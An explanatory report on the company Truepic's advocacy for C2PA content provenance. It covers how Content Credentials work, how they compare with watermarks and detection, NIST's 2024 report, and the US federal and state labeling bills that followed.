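# Truepic's policy advocacy on the provenance of AI-generated content, in the United States and abroad

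## Truepic's case for provenance and how it expects change to happen

Truepic is a US company that sells tools for authenticating photos and videos. It has worked on the problem since 2015, well before image generators became a public concern. Since 2023 it has pressed governments in the United States and abroad to respond to AI-generated content by favoring provenance, meaning a record of a piece of content's origin, making and later changes. In 2021 it helped found the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which publishes an open technical standard, also called C2PA, for writing and reading such records. Truepic sits on the coalition's steering committee with Adobe, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and the BBC. Its main spokesman on policy is Mounir Ibrahim, its head of public affairs and a former US diplomat, who traces his interest in authentic images to a posting in Damascus.

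Most of Truepic's paying customers are businesses that use photos to make decisions. Ibrahim (2024), in *Protecting Consumers from Artificial Intelligence Enabled Fraud and Scams*, named insurers that settle claims from photos and credit bureaus that vet the companies buying credit reports. Warranty claims are a newer use. According to Truepic's *Newsroom*, it authenticated images for more than 100,000 OtterBox claims in four months of 2026.

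In 2018, Truepic had 25 employees, and its technology needed to be in phones' built-in camera apps and on social media platforms to reach any scale. Chief executive Jeff McGregor acknowledged that this would probably take ten years, according to Axios' *Truepic acquires rival startup to combat deepfakes*, so the company started with industries willing to pay. Insurers, for example, lose money on fake claims and can tell claimants which app to use. Nobody can set such a requirement for the whole internet, so Truepic also works on policy.

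### How a Content Credential works

A Content Credential is a signed provenance record that follows the C2PA standard. C2PA (2025) describes its parts. When a phone that supports the standard takes a photo, its software first writes assertions, which are statements about such things as the device, the time and any edits. It then computes a hash, a short string derived from the file's data that changes if the data changes, and adds it to the record to tie the record to this image alone. Next, the software bundles everything into a claim and signs the claim with a secret cryptographic key. The signature comes with a certificate in which a certificate authority, a body that vouches for signers, confirms whose key it is. A trusted time-stamping service can also attest when the record existed. Without that time stamp, the record becomes invalid once the certificate expires.

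To check an image, a platform or verification tool recomputes the hash and compares it with the stored one, tests the signature, and looks for the certificate authority on a trust list that C2PA maintains. If everything matches, it can show viewers an icon that opens the image's history. Editing software that supports the standard adds a new record to that history and keeps the old one as an "ingredient".

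According to C2PA, a valid credential shows only that the record is well formed, has not been tampered with and was signed by someone on the trust list, not that the picture is true. In one real case, a photographer took a genuine picture of a meteor passing over a volcano, and other people reposted it with the claim that the meteor had fallen in. Even a perfect credential would confirm the photograph without correcting the false caption.

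Researchers also dispute whether the standard delivers even the narrower promise. In a security analysis, *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) concluded that the specifications do not meet their own goals. Checking tools certified by C2PA need not look for revoked certificates, an attacker can replace timestamps unnoticed, and two certified tools can give different results for the same file. C2PA had pointed to its certification program as the safeguard against faulty products, but Golaszewski and colleagues found that certification relies largely on companies' self-reporting. They advise against relying on credentials for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence for now. This advice matters for Truepic because it has offered its own work in Ukraine, where prosecutors opened investigations using its authenticated images, as proof of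 what credentials can do.

### Watermarks and detectors

The main alternative is the watermark, a signal embedded in the content itself, often invisibly, that a matching decoder can read. In *Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright*, a statement for a Senate forum in November 2023, Ibrahim (2023) argued that watermarks have a weakness whether the decoder is private or public. If only one platform has the decoder, the watermark can't be read once the image leaves that platform. If the decoder is public, forgers can use it to learn how to strip the mark from fakes or add it to real photos. An open signature standard avoids both problems in principle, because anyone can check a digital signature without gaining the ability to forge one.

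The worry about public decoders is justified. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report, warn that attackers can probe a public decoder, and they want extra safeguards before anyone releases one. Ibrahim overstated the worry about private decoders. Young and colleagues describe a middle option, in which the owner licenses the decoder to chosen parties such as journalists or social media platforms. Companies can also agree to share a watermark. Apple (2026) announced in September that it would include SynthID, Google's watermark, in most images edited on its new iPhones. These arrangements extend a watermark beyond one platform, but the owner still decides who gets access. They therefore fall short of interoperability as Truepic means it, where any company's device, software or platform can read and extend the same record.

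Credentials are data attached to a file and are easily lost, a weakness that watermarks largely avoid. A year after the forum, Ibrahim (2024), in *The critical role of interoperable content transparency and provenance in AI policy*, granted that watermarks are generally thought harder to remove and argued for combining the two. The watermark carries an identifier, which a decoder can use to fetch a copy of the credential stored elsewhere if a platform has discarded the original. Young and colleagues also favor this pairing, but they cite attacks that remove even advanced watermarks with little visible damage, so the pairing protects against careless handling much better than against a skilled adversary.

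Detection, which means estimating from the content alone whether AI made or altered it, gets shorter treatment. Ibrahim calls it "probabilistic at best" when done in real time and at scale. That is fair, but a signature check gives a firm answer only for files that carry a signature, and someone making a fake to deceive will pick a tool that adds none. For those files, an estimate may be all anyone can get. Truepic seems to have understood this early. In 2018 it bought Fourandsix, whose software checked existing photos for signs of alteration, because it needed a way to deal with pictures taken without its own technology. Truepic seems to rank detection below provenance rather than reject it.

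### From the camera to the public

Ibrahim's 2023 statement outlines how he expects change to happen. Cameras and AI generators would sign content when it is created, and enough makers would adopt the standard for signed content to become common. Platforms would keep and display the provenance record, and the public would learn to read it. Government would help by using credentials on its own media and by funding education and research.

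Truepic prioritizes signing files when they are created, because any later signer has to trust that nobody has already altered the file. It worked with the chip maker Qualcomm to build signing into a protected area of a smartphone processor, for both real photos and images that AI generates on the phone. Young and colleagues support the general case for secure hardware, arguing that ordinary offline cameras cannot produce high-confidence records without it.

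Ibrahim treats signing AI output as good practice by the generator, but for privacy reasons he wants credentials on real photographs to be opt-in, a mode the photographer selects like portrait or video. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* (2025) notes that records can hold precise locations and times, that users can redact only some of this, and that C2PA's own harms assessment lists misuse by governments as a potential harm. Opting out protects a photographer from those risks, but World Privacy Forum also warns that the absence of a credential can count against an image. If Truepic succeeds and signed photos become normal, unsigned ones will look suspicious, and photographers who opt out will be at a greater disadvantage than they are today.

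Images lose their credentials most visibly on platforms. Under the arrangement that Ibrahim described in November 2024, OpenAI attaches a credential to an image made with ChatGPT, and Truepic's certificate authority backs the signature. When the user posts the image on LinkedIn, the site recognizes the certificate and alerts viewers that AI created the picture. If someone else then downloads the image and uploads it to a platform that does not support the standard, that platform's software routinely discards the attached data. Viewers there see the same picture without a label and cannot tell that it ever had one. Taking a screenshot would also remove the credential.

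Ibrahim acknowledged this problem in both of his Senate submissions, and later evidence suggests that it persists. *C2PA Investigations* (2025), a post by the software developer Tim Bray, describes how hard it was to find a credentialed photo online. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) still lists most upload paths among the things that strip credentials. Bray adds that stripping is arguably a sensible default on social media, since it protects users who don't realize what their files contain. Ibrahim replies that a credential differs from ordinary hidden data because a photographer or an AI company attached it on purpose. Platforms could therefore keep credentials and delete the rest, but his argument gives them no particular reason to do so.

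### Whether viewers use the record

Even if the record survives, the public has to understand it, which Ibrahim called perhaps a larger challenge than adoption. As a starting point for research, he pointed to *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, by Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023). The researchers analyzed 595 valid responses from participants in the US and UK. Each person scrolled through a mock Twitter feed with seven images and two videos, and rated on five-point scales how much they trusted each item and how much they agreed with a claim about it. They then rated the same items again with an added icon that opened a provenance panel. About half the participants saw only intact records. The others also saw some records marked incomplete, which happens after an edit in software that does not support the standard, or invalid, which indicates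 tampering.

| What participants saw | Change in trust | Change in perceived accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive composite, lifestyle topic | −0.75 | −0.92 |
| Deceptive composite, national topic | −0.65 | −0.82 |
| Honest item, every record in the feed intact | +0.05 (not significant) | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Honest item, intact record among broken ones | +0.19 | +0.20 |
| Honest item, incomplete record | −0.53 | −0.45 |
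| Honest item, invalid record | −1.14 | −1.24 |

The top rows support Truepic's case, since people who learned that a picture was a composite of several others trusted it less and judged it more accurately. The bottom rows show a risk, since participants treated a fault in the record as a fault in the picture and came to doubt honest news images. Patchy adoption produces incomplete records, so a long transition could do real damage of this kind.

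The study's feed included only two items with each kind of broken record. No group rated the feed twice without labels, so part of the shift may come from seeing the items a second time, although ratings of honest items with intact records hardly changed. More important for the theory of change, the researchers showed everyone a picture guide to the icon beforehand, and a couple of participants volunteered that they would otherwise have missed it. The results therefore apply to people who have been told where to look, and don't show how many would tap an icon in their own feed. *Signals of Provenance* (2025) has since studied how both sighted and blind people navigate such indicators. But in January 2026 Young and colleagues were still urging C2PA and its members to sponsor research on how people use and read these signals.

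Ibrahim wants government to help fill this gap. In 2023 he proposed that agencies put credentials on official communications, which would make the icon familiar, and that bodies such as the National Science Foundation fund research on how to explain it. Neither proposal applies to the platforms. Ibrahim wrote that they "must not" strip credentials, but in the 2023 statement he did not ask for a law to stop them. By October 2024 he acknowledged that disclosure might come through mandates or industry practice.

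### Truepic's commercial interest

Truepic stands to gain if governments take this advice. It sells capture tools that write credentials and has supplied the certificate authority behind OpenAI's signatures, so wider use of C2PA means a larger market for both. Its backers have a stake too. Truepic's *Our story* lists Adobe, Sony and M12, Microsoft's venture fund, among the company's investors, and Adobe, Sony and Microsoft all belong to C2PA. The research also has some overlap, since two of the Feng study's five authors worked at Adobe and one at the BBC.

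Truepic responds that the standard is open and that any organization can adopt it, contribute to it and build on it. Ibrahim also counters that loosely drafted laws on "watermarking" could favor proprietary systems. The point about openness has substance because C2PA admits any certificate authority that meets its published requirements, so a law favoring the standard would also help Truepic's competitors. Such a law would still favor companies that already have products to sell. Openness also does not show that credentials work better than the alternatives, a claim that has to rest on evidence about security, platforms and viewers.

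### AI decisions and Apple's separate path

In October 2026 Ibrahim extended the argument to decisions made with AI. In *Image Authentication Should be a Condition of AI Decisions*, Ibrahim (2026) notes that AI systems now help decide matters from insurance claims to drone strikes, often on visual evidence. He wants companies and governments to ensure that every consequential decision rests on authenticated images, especially where AI is the decider. He doubts that AI will learn to spot visual deception reliably, because bad actors can use models that leave no markers, and simple edits to a date or location need no AI at all. His figures come from a survey by Verisk, an insurance data company, in which 99% of insurers said they had encountered manipulated or AI-altered documents and only 32% felt very confident about detecting deepfakes. These figures reflect insurers' own impressions, and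 Ibrahim does not mention that Verisk is a business partner of Truepic. Two weeks before the article, Truepic had announced that its authentication was available inside Verisk's claims system.

The new argument avoids the two weakest points in the older one. When an insurer's software receives a photo straight from an authenticated camera app, no social media platform can strip the record and no member of the public has to notice an icon. This is the business Truepic built while it waited for the phone makers. But the new argument puts some strain on the opt-in principle. If an AI system will only consider authenticated photos, claimants who would rather not sign a picture, or whose phones can't sign one, no longer have much of a choice.

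Phone makers, meanwhile, have begun to build provenance into their cameras. In September 2026 Apple introduced Reference Image on the iPhone 18 Pro models, an opt-in camera mode in which the sensor signs the raw pixels before any other software processes them. The user can later send this "digital negative" to Apple's cloud servers, which develop it into a viewable image and add an Apple signature. The photographer can edit the ordinary photo freely and keep the reference version for comparison.

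The design came eight years into McGregor's ten-year quest. It resembles the optional signing at capture, in secure hardware and in the phone's own camera, that Truepic has long recommended, but Apple did not use C2PA. In a technical post, Apple (2026) criticized approaches based on that standard for attaching data after capture, for failing if anyone compromises a single step in the editing chain, and for creating privacy risks by tying images to a device or a person. Every Reference Image carries the same Apple signature, so an outsider cannot link two pictures to one phone.

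Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, called the feature the most reliable capture method yet seen. Gregory works at the human rights group WITNESS and helped write C2PA's harms assessment, and Apple briefed him before the launch. He noted that Apple does not specify whether its fraud checks catch a photo of a screen, an old trick that would give a fake image a genuine sensor signature. Developers raised the same objection, according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026).

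Reference Image supports half of Truepic's forecast, the half about device adoption. Apple, a major phone maker, now authenticates real photos in the camera, at least on its most expensive models. The mode was unavailable in China at launch, and EU users could view reference images but not capture them. There has been less progress on interoperability. A Google Pixel phone writes a C2PA record, which a checker tests against the coalition's trust list, while an iPhone's Reference Image depends on Apple's signature alone. Apple lets other developers display its reference images on Apple operating systems, but a platform that wants to recognize photos from both phones will have to support two systems.

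## The 2023 executive order and Truepic's comments to NIST

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a long directive to federal agencies on artificial intelligence. Section 4.5 dealt with synthetic content, meaning images, video, audio or text that algorithms have generated or significantly modified. It gave the Commerce Department 240 days to send the White House a report on existing and potential standards, tools and methods for authenticating content and tracking its provenance, labeling synthetic content, "such as using watermarking", and detecting it. The report also had to cover ways to stop AI from producing child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images, and ways to test the software involved.

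Commerce then had 180 days after the report to issue guidance, and a further step would give federal agencies guidance on labeling and authenticating their own content. Section 4.5 put no duty on camera makers, AI developers or social media platforms. Its opening sentence limited the goal of establishing authenticity and provenance to content "produced by the Federal Government or on its behalf". In its timeline *2023 in review*, Truepic quoted that sentence but stopped just before those words, which makes the goal look much broader than it was.

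In November 2023, however, Ibrahim proposed that agencies put credentials on official communications, a specific version of something the order had already started.

### The order's definition of watermarking

The order defines watermarking as embedding information that is typically difficult to remove in AI outputs, to verify their authenticity or facts about their provenance, modification or transmission. In October 2024 Ibrahim complained that policymakers and journalists often use "watermarking" as "a catch-all term for digital transparency".

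The complaint applies only partly to the order. The purposes in its definition of watermarking are broad enough to cover most of what a Content Credential does. But a credential attached to a file is easy to remove, so it would probably fall outside the definition. So would any mark on a genuine photograph, because the definition covers only AI outputs. Section 4.5 also lists provenance tracking, labeling and detection separately, and gives watermarking as one example of labeling, so its drafters knew that these were different things.

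The definition left room for vendors to interpret it to fit their own products. Riley McCormack, chief executive of the watermarking company Digimarc, argued that a digital watermark needs five characteristics to satisfy the order, including being covert and machine-readable, neither of which the definition requires.

### How Truepic described the order

Truepic welcomed the order in a late-2023 newsletter, *Impact of Executive Order on AI and Visual Transparency*, writing that the United States was making "significant strides" and singling out section 4.5. The newsletter said the order emphasized labeling, watermarking and transparency. It did not object to the word "watermarking" or call for interoperability. It also carried comments from three outside guests. Among them, Shanthi Kalathil, a former National Security Council official, thought the order moved in the right direction but cautioned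 that executive action "can only go so far". Megan Shahi of the Center for American Progress, a think tank, praised it for promoting watermarking and other authentication mechanisms.

Ibrahim was more pointed in his Senate forum statement a month later. He listed the order among several signs of a trend toward transparency, and wanted governments to add the condition that the technical standards must be interoperable. He called an open standard the best option at internet scale, though "not a silver bullet".

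In an October 2024 blog post, Ibrahim wrote that the order had underscored the importance of "interoperable standards for traceable and tamper-evident content provenance". The relevant passages, which are the instructions for the report and the definition of watermarking, mention neither interoperability nor tamper-evidence. Ibrahim also wrote that the order instructs agencies to develop labeling and provenance mechanisms, quoting a policy statement in which the administration says it "will help develop" them. That reading is defensible, since agencies had to follow the order's principles. The claim about interoperability is harder to defend, because it credits the government with a position that Truepic had been urging it to adopt.

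### Two filings at NIST

NIST, the Commerce Department agency that writes technical guidance, had to help write the report. In December 2023, it published a request for information on how well labels survive manipulation, how malicious actors might get around them, and whether small organizations could afford them (NIST, 2023). In describing the report, NIST referred to "science-backed and non-proprietary standards", while the order's instructions use only "science-backed". The term "non-proprietary" is closer to Truepic's case for an open standard than anything in those instructions, but NIST did not explain where it came from.

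Truepic responded on February 2, 2024, the last day allowed, according to NIST's list of responses. C2PA had responded a day earlier. The list has about 240 entries, many of them on other parts of the order. NIST explained in *Develop a report on authenticating, labeling, or detecting synthetic content* that it planned to use the responses in writing its draft. The draft came out on April 29, and Truepic and C2PA each commented on it on May 31. NIST's list of comments on the draft has just under 50 entries.

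These lists show that Truepic took part at both stages, but not what it asked for. Neither filing's text is readily available, and Ibrahim mentions NIST's draft in the October 2024 post but doesn't describe what Truepic told the agency about it. C2PA's filings can't establish Truepic's position either, because the coalition speaks for many companies, some of which, such as Google, have their own watermarks to promote.

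### What changed between the draft and the final report

NIST published a draft of *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* in April 2024 and the final version that November. Both versions survey techniques without setting rules, and the final version includes a disclaimer that naming a company or product does not imply endorsement.

| Subject | Draft, April 2024 | Final report, November 2024 |
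|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Names C2PA in passing and uses another group's labels for AI images as its example | Describes C2PA's standard in a subsection of its own and calls for more security testing |
| Watermarks | Many covert watermarks are vulnerable to tampering | Most current schemes are vulnerable to removal |
| Interoperability | Tracking is complete only if every tool and platform uses the same framework | Tools and users would have to opt into a shared framework and use it consistently |
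| Limits | No technique is a complete solution on its own | The same, and most approaches may be years from wide use on mobile devices |

One change bears directly on Ibrahim's complaint about vocabulary. In the draft, NIST defined watermarking only as embedding information in content while making it hard to remove. In the final report, it added the distinction Truepic wanted policymakers to make: a watermark's information is in the content itself, in the pixels or words, and not in a separate channel such as metadata fields.

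The changes on metadata are less favorable to Truepic. NIST wrote in the draft that a digital signature "can provide confidence about the contents of the metadata". In the final report, which is stricter, NIST explains that a signature works like a notary's, showing that the signer vouched for the record at a given time. The signer may still be wrong, and AI inside the camera may already have processed a photo before it was signed.

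The new subsection on C2PA gives the standard more prominence but does not endorse it. NIST noted that the main evaluation of C2PA so far was the coalition's own assessment of potential harms. It suggested independent threat evaluations and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. It also reported that outside experts had raised concerns about the standard's security and complexity. One of the critiques it linked to comes from the project behind SEAL, a competing method of signing files. In 2026, Golaszewski and colleagues published a critical security analysis of the kind NIST had called for.

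On watermarks, NIST described much the same dilemma over private and public decoders that Ibrahim had presented to the Senate forum. The final report also includes evidence that attackers can remove watermarks. Researchers have proved mathematically that anyone can remove an image watermark that changes the pixels only slightly, by adding noise and then cleaning the image up. For AI-generated texts of about 225 words, repeated paraphrasing can cut the detection rate to 20%.

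Ibrahim treats the dilemma as a reason to prefer an open standard based on signatures. NIST instead listed it as a research problem and called for watermarks that combine the scalability of public schemes with the security of private ones.

The added warning about mobile devices is relevant to Truepic's work with Qualcomm, which the two companies had announced a year earlier. The warning is compatible with that announcement, because a chip can have the capability without it being widely used. NIST's caution still looks about right. Apple introduced sensor-level signing less than two years after the report, but only on its most expensive phones.

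### Where the final report matches Truepic's position

NIST's final report matches Truepic's public position on several points. NIST applies provenance tracking to genuine as well as synthetic media. It describes pairing watermarks with signed metadata, as Ibrahim had recommended a month earlier. It regards international standards as a way to achieve interoperability. It also calls automated detection a "cat-and-mouse game" and suggests that detection may suit analysts better than the general public.

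None of this shows that Truepic changed NIST's position. The sentence on international standards was already in the draft in nearly identical form, so Truepic's May comment can't have produced it. Truepic's February response could have led to the sentence, but so could many of the other responses. The executive order had already put provenance first on its list of subjects.

Other companies made similar arguments. Verance, which sells watermarking technology, commented on the draft that authenticating genuine media is as important as authenticating synthetic media, and that watermarks offer a durable way to find provenance records. Both ideas, which Truepic shares, appear in the final report. Even with the texts of Truepic's filings, showing that it influenced the report would require finding a change that Truepic had requested and nobody else had. The new definition of watermarking may be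 such a change, but Adobe, Digimarc and C2PA also commented on the draft and had their own reasons to care about the definition.

### Critics of the technical approach

Online safety specialists Renée DiResta and Dave Willner argued that the order overemphasized technical solutions. NIST partly conceded the point in its final report. It wrote that technical methods affect society only through the people and organizations that use them, and that these methods may need support from education, regulation and market incentives. NIST largely kept those subjects outside the report's scope because the order had asked for standards and tools.

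Truepic's answer to this criticism is incomplete. In his forum statement, Ibrahim compared credentials to nutrition labels, which prompt people to use their media literacy skills before making an important decision. But the public education he asked for would mostly teach people what credentials mean, so it would support the technical solution rather than offer an alternative. Someone who shares a misleading picture because it suits their politics may care little about its label.

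Ben Colman, chief executive of the deepfake detection company Reality Defender, raised a different objection. Within days of the signing, he warned in *Dangerous Limitations in the AI Executive Order* that bad actors would not comply with labeling schemes. Colman had a commercial reason to play down labels, just as Truepic has one to promote them, but his point is still sound. NIST noted in the final report that anyone with access to the code that runs a model can usually disable its watermarking without retraining it.

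Truepic replies that labels can be useful even if they don't catch liars. In the October 2024 post, Ibrahim described a shift toward "verifying what is authentic rather than trying to detect what is fake". If genuine photos carry credentials, a forger's refusal to label a fake matters less, because viewers will have come to expect credentials that the fake lacks. NIST similarly observed that missing provenance data could become a signal where people would expect to find it.

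This reply depends on widespread adoption of credentials, which had not happened by 2024 and still has not. As long as most genuine pictures are unsigned, a missing credential is almost no evidence that a picture is fake, so a newsroom with a suspicious video still needs detection or human investigation.

### After the order's revocation

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, as the advertising trade group 4As noted in *White House Seeks Public Comment on U.S. AI Strategy*. The revocation removed the basis for the steps that would have followed the report, including guidance to agencies on authenticating their own content. Truepic lost one possible way to achieve the federal use of credentials that Ibrahim had proposed.

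In the same month, the Defense Department's National Security Agency and cybersecurity agencies in Australia, Canada and Britain issued guidance encouraging organizations to adopt Content Credentials. This went further than NIST, which had described the standard without recommending it, but it was also not mandatory.

Truepic adjusted to the new administration's priorities. When the White House released an AI Action Plan aimed mainly at speeding up development, the company, whose customers need images they can rely on as evidence, drew attention to the plan's section on synthetic media in the legal system. In *AI Action Plan accelerates AI development, highlights risks to legal system*, Truepic called that section "often overlooked" and welcomed it for recognizing the risks to courts and the economy.

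The order that prompted NIST's final report is no longer in effect, so it does not require anyone in government to turn the report into guidance. The report is still on NIST's publications site, and companies and lawmakers can use it as a technical reference, but it is not binding.

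## Labeling and provenance bills in Congress and the states

Only legislators could make ideas like those in NIST's report mandatory for companies. Mounir Ibrahim presented Truepic's case to Congress at a House hearing on November 8, 2023, a Senate forum three weeks later, and a Senate hearing on November 19, 2024. His position on the technology was consistent, but what he wanted the law to do is less clear. His requests ranged from research grants to rules for AI models, and he stopped short of endorsing a labeling bill.

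### The House hearing

The House subcommittee met to discuss deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI. Before any witness spoke, the chair, Nancy Mace, presented provenance as a way to reduce the risk, according to the House Oversight Committee's published transcript, *Advances in Deepfake Technology* (2024). Ibrahim then said that hearings could educate the public, legislation "can be powerful", and agencies could put Content Credentials on their own communications.

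He said more in response to members' questions. When Mace asked about gaps in the law on deepfake pornography, he encouraged examining laws and what AI models could do to "pre-mark" their output so that others could track it and take it down. This was the closest he came to asking Congress for a mandate, though he only suggested looking into one.

When Representative Tim Burchett asked about child sexual abuse material, Ibrahim described putting an invisible watermark, which police could decode, on every image a generator makes. Three weeks later he told the Senate forum that closed watermarking systems would not be enough at internet scale. The statements are compatible, but they show that Truepic's objection to proprietary watermarks depends on who needs to read them.

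David Doermann, a computer scientist who had managed research on detecting manipulated media at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, agreed with Ibrahim that detection would not solve the problem. He put its accuracy at perhaps 85%, and said that even 99.9% would produce too many false alarms on the largest platforms. He was more skeptical than Ibrahim about marking. Representative William Timmons asked whether Congress could require identifying data in altered images, treat videos without it as malicious, and have AI delete them. Doermann replied that people making malicious fakes would ignore the rule, that it would force individuals to mark their content, and that forgers could fake the data. Timmons' idea would also have written into law the treatment of unsigned images that worried the World Privacy Forum.

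Sam Gregory of WITNESS took a position closer to Ibrahim's. He wanted provenance for AI content and, where people chose it, for human-made content too, provided that systems did not collect personal information by default and recorded how media was made rather than who made it. He gave detection a larger role than Ibrahim did and asked for federal investment in it, because journalists, rights defenders and election officials lacked reliable tools.

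Gregory also pointed out that neither provenance nor detection does much about sexual deepfakes, which harm their victims even when viewers know they are fake. This objection applies less to Ibrahim's suggestion, because a mark that helps police trace an image could be useful even if a label is not. But Ibrahim acknowledged that much of this material comes from open-source models, whose users can usually switch the marking off.

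The committee's *Hearing Wrap Up Action Needed to Combat Proliferation of Harmful Deepfakes* included the takeaway that authenticating provenance can help maintain public confidence, and cited Ibrahim. Mace's opening remarks suggest that Ibrahim was reinforcing a view she already held.

### What Truepic asked for

Truepic's clearest request was for funding for education and research, which Ibrahim called "the most immediate area" for government support in his 2024 testimony. In written answers after the hearing, he added awareness campaigns for industries such as banking and insurance, and forums where companies could compare defenses against fraud. He also proposed grants or tax incentives for companies that invest in fraud prevention, as a way to act "without imposing new mandates or regulatory burdens".

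His request for government use of the technology changed over the year. In 2023 he wanted agencies to sign what they publish. In the 2024 answers he asked Congress to consider earmarking funds for agencies to adopt the same anti-fraud tools as businesses, and named the Small Business Administration and FEMA. Like insurers, these agencies have to judge claims from the public, so the second request is much closer to what Truepic sells. The company would be an obvious bidder for the work.

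Ibrahim had told the forum that platforms "must not" strip credentials, which was stronger language than his request. At the 2024 hearing, Senator Ben Ray Luján asked whether displaying provenance information should remain voluntary. Ibrahim said yes for authentic photos, explaining that it should be his choice whether to add credentials to a picture he takes. He called AI generators "a slightly different approach" because they build the marking in. His answer was about attaching credentials, although Luján had asked about displaying them.

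Luján followed up in writing, asking specifically whether disclosure by social media companies should be voluntary or mandatory. Ibrahim replied that it was "essential" for platforms to relay the information. He wrote that they should always make clear whether content came from AI or a camera, but could decide whether to show the time or location. He did not say whether the law should require any of this. Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports, answering the same question, said his organization supported mandates for both platforms and AI generators.

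Ibrahim told the senators that consumer services such as online marketplaces and dating sites, unlike insurers, had faced neither financial incentives nor consequences that would push them to be more transparent. He welcomed early steps by LinkedIn, Meta, YouTube and TikTok but said they could do much more. If he is right, companies will do least voluntarily where the public sees most of its images, and none of his specific proposals to Congress addressed that problem.

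### Measures in Congress

| Measure | What it would do | Outcome | What Truepic said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake Task Force Act (2021) | Set up a temporary federal task force on forged content and provenance | Left committee in 2022, then lapsed | Cited it as a sign of bipartisan interest |
| Defense authorization acts | Require studies of deepfakes and a trial of provenance for military media | Enacted | Cited the "NDAA" without naming a provision |
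| AI Labeling Act (2023) | Require generators to put a visible notice and metadata on their output | Stayed in committee | Did not mention it in its Senate submissions |
| Senate AI roadmap (2024) | Recommend incentives for AI and camera makers, and possibly duties for platforms | Not binding | Quoted it and urged senators to consider provenance "in line with" it |
| COPIED Act (2024, reintroduced 2025) | Make AI tools offer provenance marking and stop platforms removing it | Referred to committee in April 2025 | Described it without endorsing it |

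Senators Rob Portman and Gary Peters introduced the first of these bills, *To establish the National Deepfake and Digital Provenance Task Force* (2021), in July 2021. The task force would have explored whether a uniform provenance standard could help against forgeries, a question that suited Truepic well. The bill would have put no duties on companies. SIIA, a software industry association, backed adding it to that year's defense bill. ProPublica's bill tracker shows no action after May 2022, so the bill was already dead when Ibrahim mentioned it to the House in 2023 and again in his survey of AI policy in October 2024.

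Congress passes a defense bill every year, which makes it a convenient place to attach smaller measures. An earlier proposal by the same two senators, requiring the Department of Homeland Security to study deepfakes annually, became law this way, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Eyes DHS Task Force to Combat Deepfakes*. The defense act that President Biden signed in December 2023 went further and directed the Pentagon to set up a course and a pilot program on provenance for its own media, a modest version of the government use that Truepic wants.

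The four senators to whom Ibrahim had addressed his forum statement published their roadmap in May 2024. They recommended legislation giving makers of AI software, cameras and microphones an incentive to provide provenance information. They also wanted Congress to consider requiring platforms, or giving them incentives, to keep that information available. Both ideas match what Ibrahim had told them. He may have had some influence, but Truepic was one of many participants in a long series of forums, and others in C2PA wanted the same things.

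When Ibrahim cited the roadmap that November, he asked the committee only to "consider how establishing provenance" could help. He left out the possible requirement for platforms, so his request was weaker on this point than the senators' recommendation.

The COPIED Act comes closest to meeting his demand that platforms stop stripping credentials, because it would make doing so illegal in most cases. It is weaker than Truepic would like on AI output, since it would let users decide whether to attach a record. It would also bar companies from training AI on marked work without permission, so Truepic's AI partners have a reason to dislike it. Truepic's *Americans more skeptical of online content since last presidential election*, a 2024 newsletter, summarized the bill and named supporters such as the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, but did not list Truepic among them. The current version would allow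 two years for rules on provenance tools and platform conduct, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1396*.

Ibrahim had good opportunities to endorse one of these bills. Senators Maria Cantwell and Marsha Blackburn, who wrote the COPIED Act with Martin Heinrich, both asked him questions in connection with the 2024 hearing. So did Brian Schatz, an author of the AI Labeling Act, who asked whether it was better to authenticate content or label AI output. Ibrahim answered that the two approaches complement each other, and mentioned neither bill.

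Mondaq's *Senators Hold Hearing on AI Fraud and Scams* reported that Senator John Hickenlooper, who chaired that hearing, hoped to pass five AI bills within weeks. One of them, the Take It Down Act, became law in May 2025. It criminalizes publishing non-consensual intimate images, including AI-generated ones, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a victim's request. The law does not require provenance information, which is consistent with Gregory's point that labels do little for these victims.

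A newer U.S. House bill, the *Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act* (2026), would have NIST convene task forces on provenance data, watermarks and digital fingerprints, and pass the results to private standards bodies. Another newer bill, from Representative Bill Foster, would have federal agencies label AI-generated material they release to the public, according to Citizen Portal's *Rep. Bill Foster urges labeling requirement for AI-generated federal communications*, an automated summary of Foster's remarks. Ibrahim wants agencies to go further and also authenticate the real content in their communications. It is unclear whether Truepic supports either bill.

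### The states

Truepic was bolder about state law. In October 2024, Ibrahim praised California's AB 3211 as "a thoughtful piece of legislation" and a model for later work, citing the need for "clear and enforceable standards". The bill would have required AI providers to put provenance data in their output, large platforms to disclose it, and makers of new cameras to offer it as an option. This is the clearest case of Truepic favoring a mandate, although Ibrahim's praise came after the bill had stalled in the state senate that August. OpenAI, Microsoft and Adobe had supported the bill, so Truepic could have supported a mandate without breaking with its largest partners.

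In the same post, Ibrahim described New York bills that would apply interoperable provenance to AI output and make it optional for other content, which is almost exactly Truepic's policy. He also wrote that Utah had already required disclosure and provenance in online advertisements, but Utah's 2024 law, SB 131, covers only political messages containing synthetic media.

California went on to pass much of what AB 3211 had proposed. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 942, the AI Transparency Act, in September 2024, and AB 853, which delayed and expanded it, in October 2025. Together they set these duties:

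| Who | Duty | Start date set by AB 853 |
|---|---|---|
| AI providers with over 1 million monthly users | Put a hidden record in images, video and audio, offer users a visible label, and provide a free detection tool | August 2, 2026 |
| Platforms with over 2 million monthly users | Find provenance data, show it to users, and not knowingly strip it | January 1, 2027 |
| Sites that host AI models for download | Not knowingly offer a generator that omits the required marks | January 1, 2027 |
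| Makers of cameras and phones | Offer a hidden record in new devices, switched on by default | January 1, 2028 |

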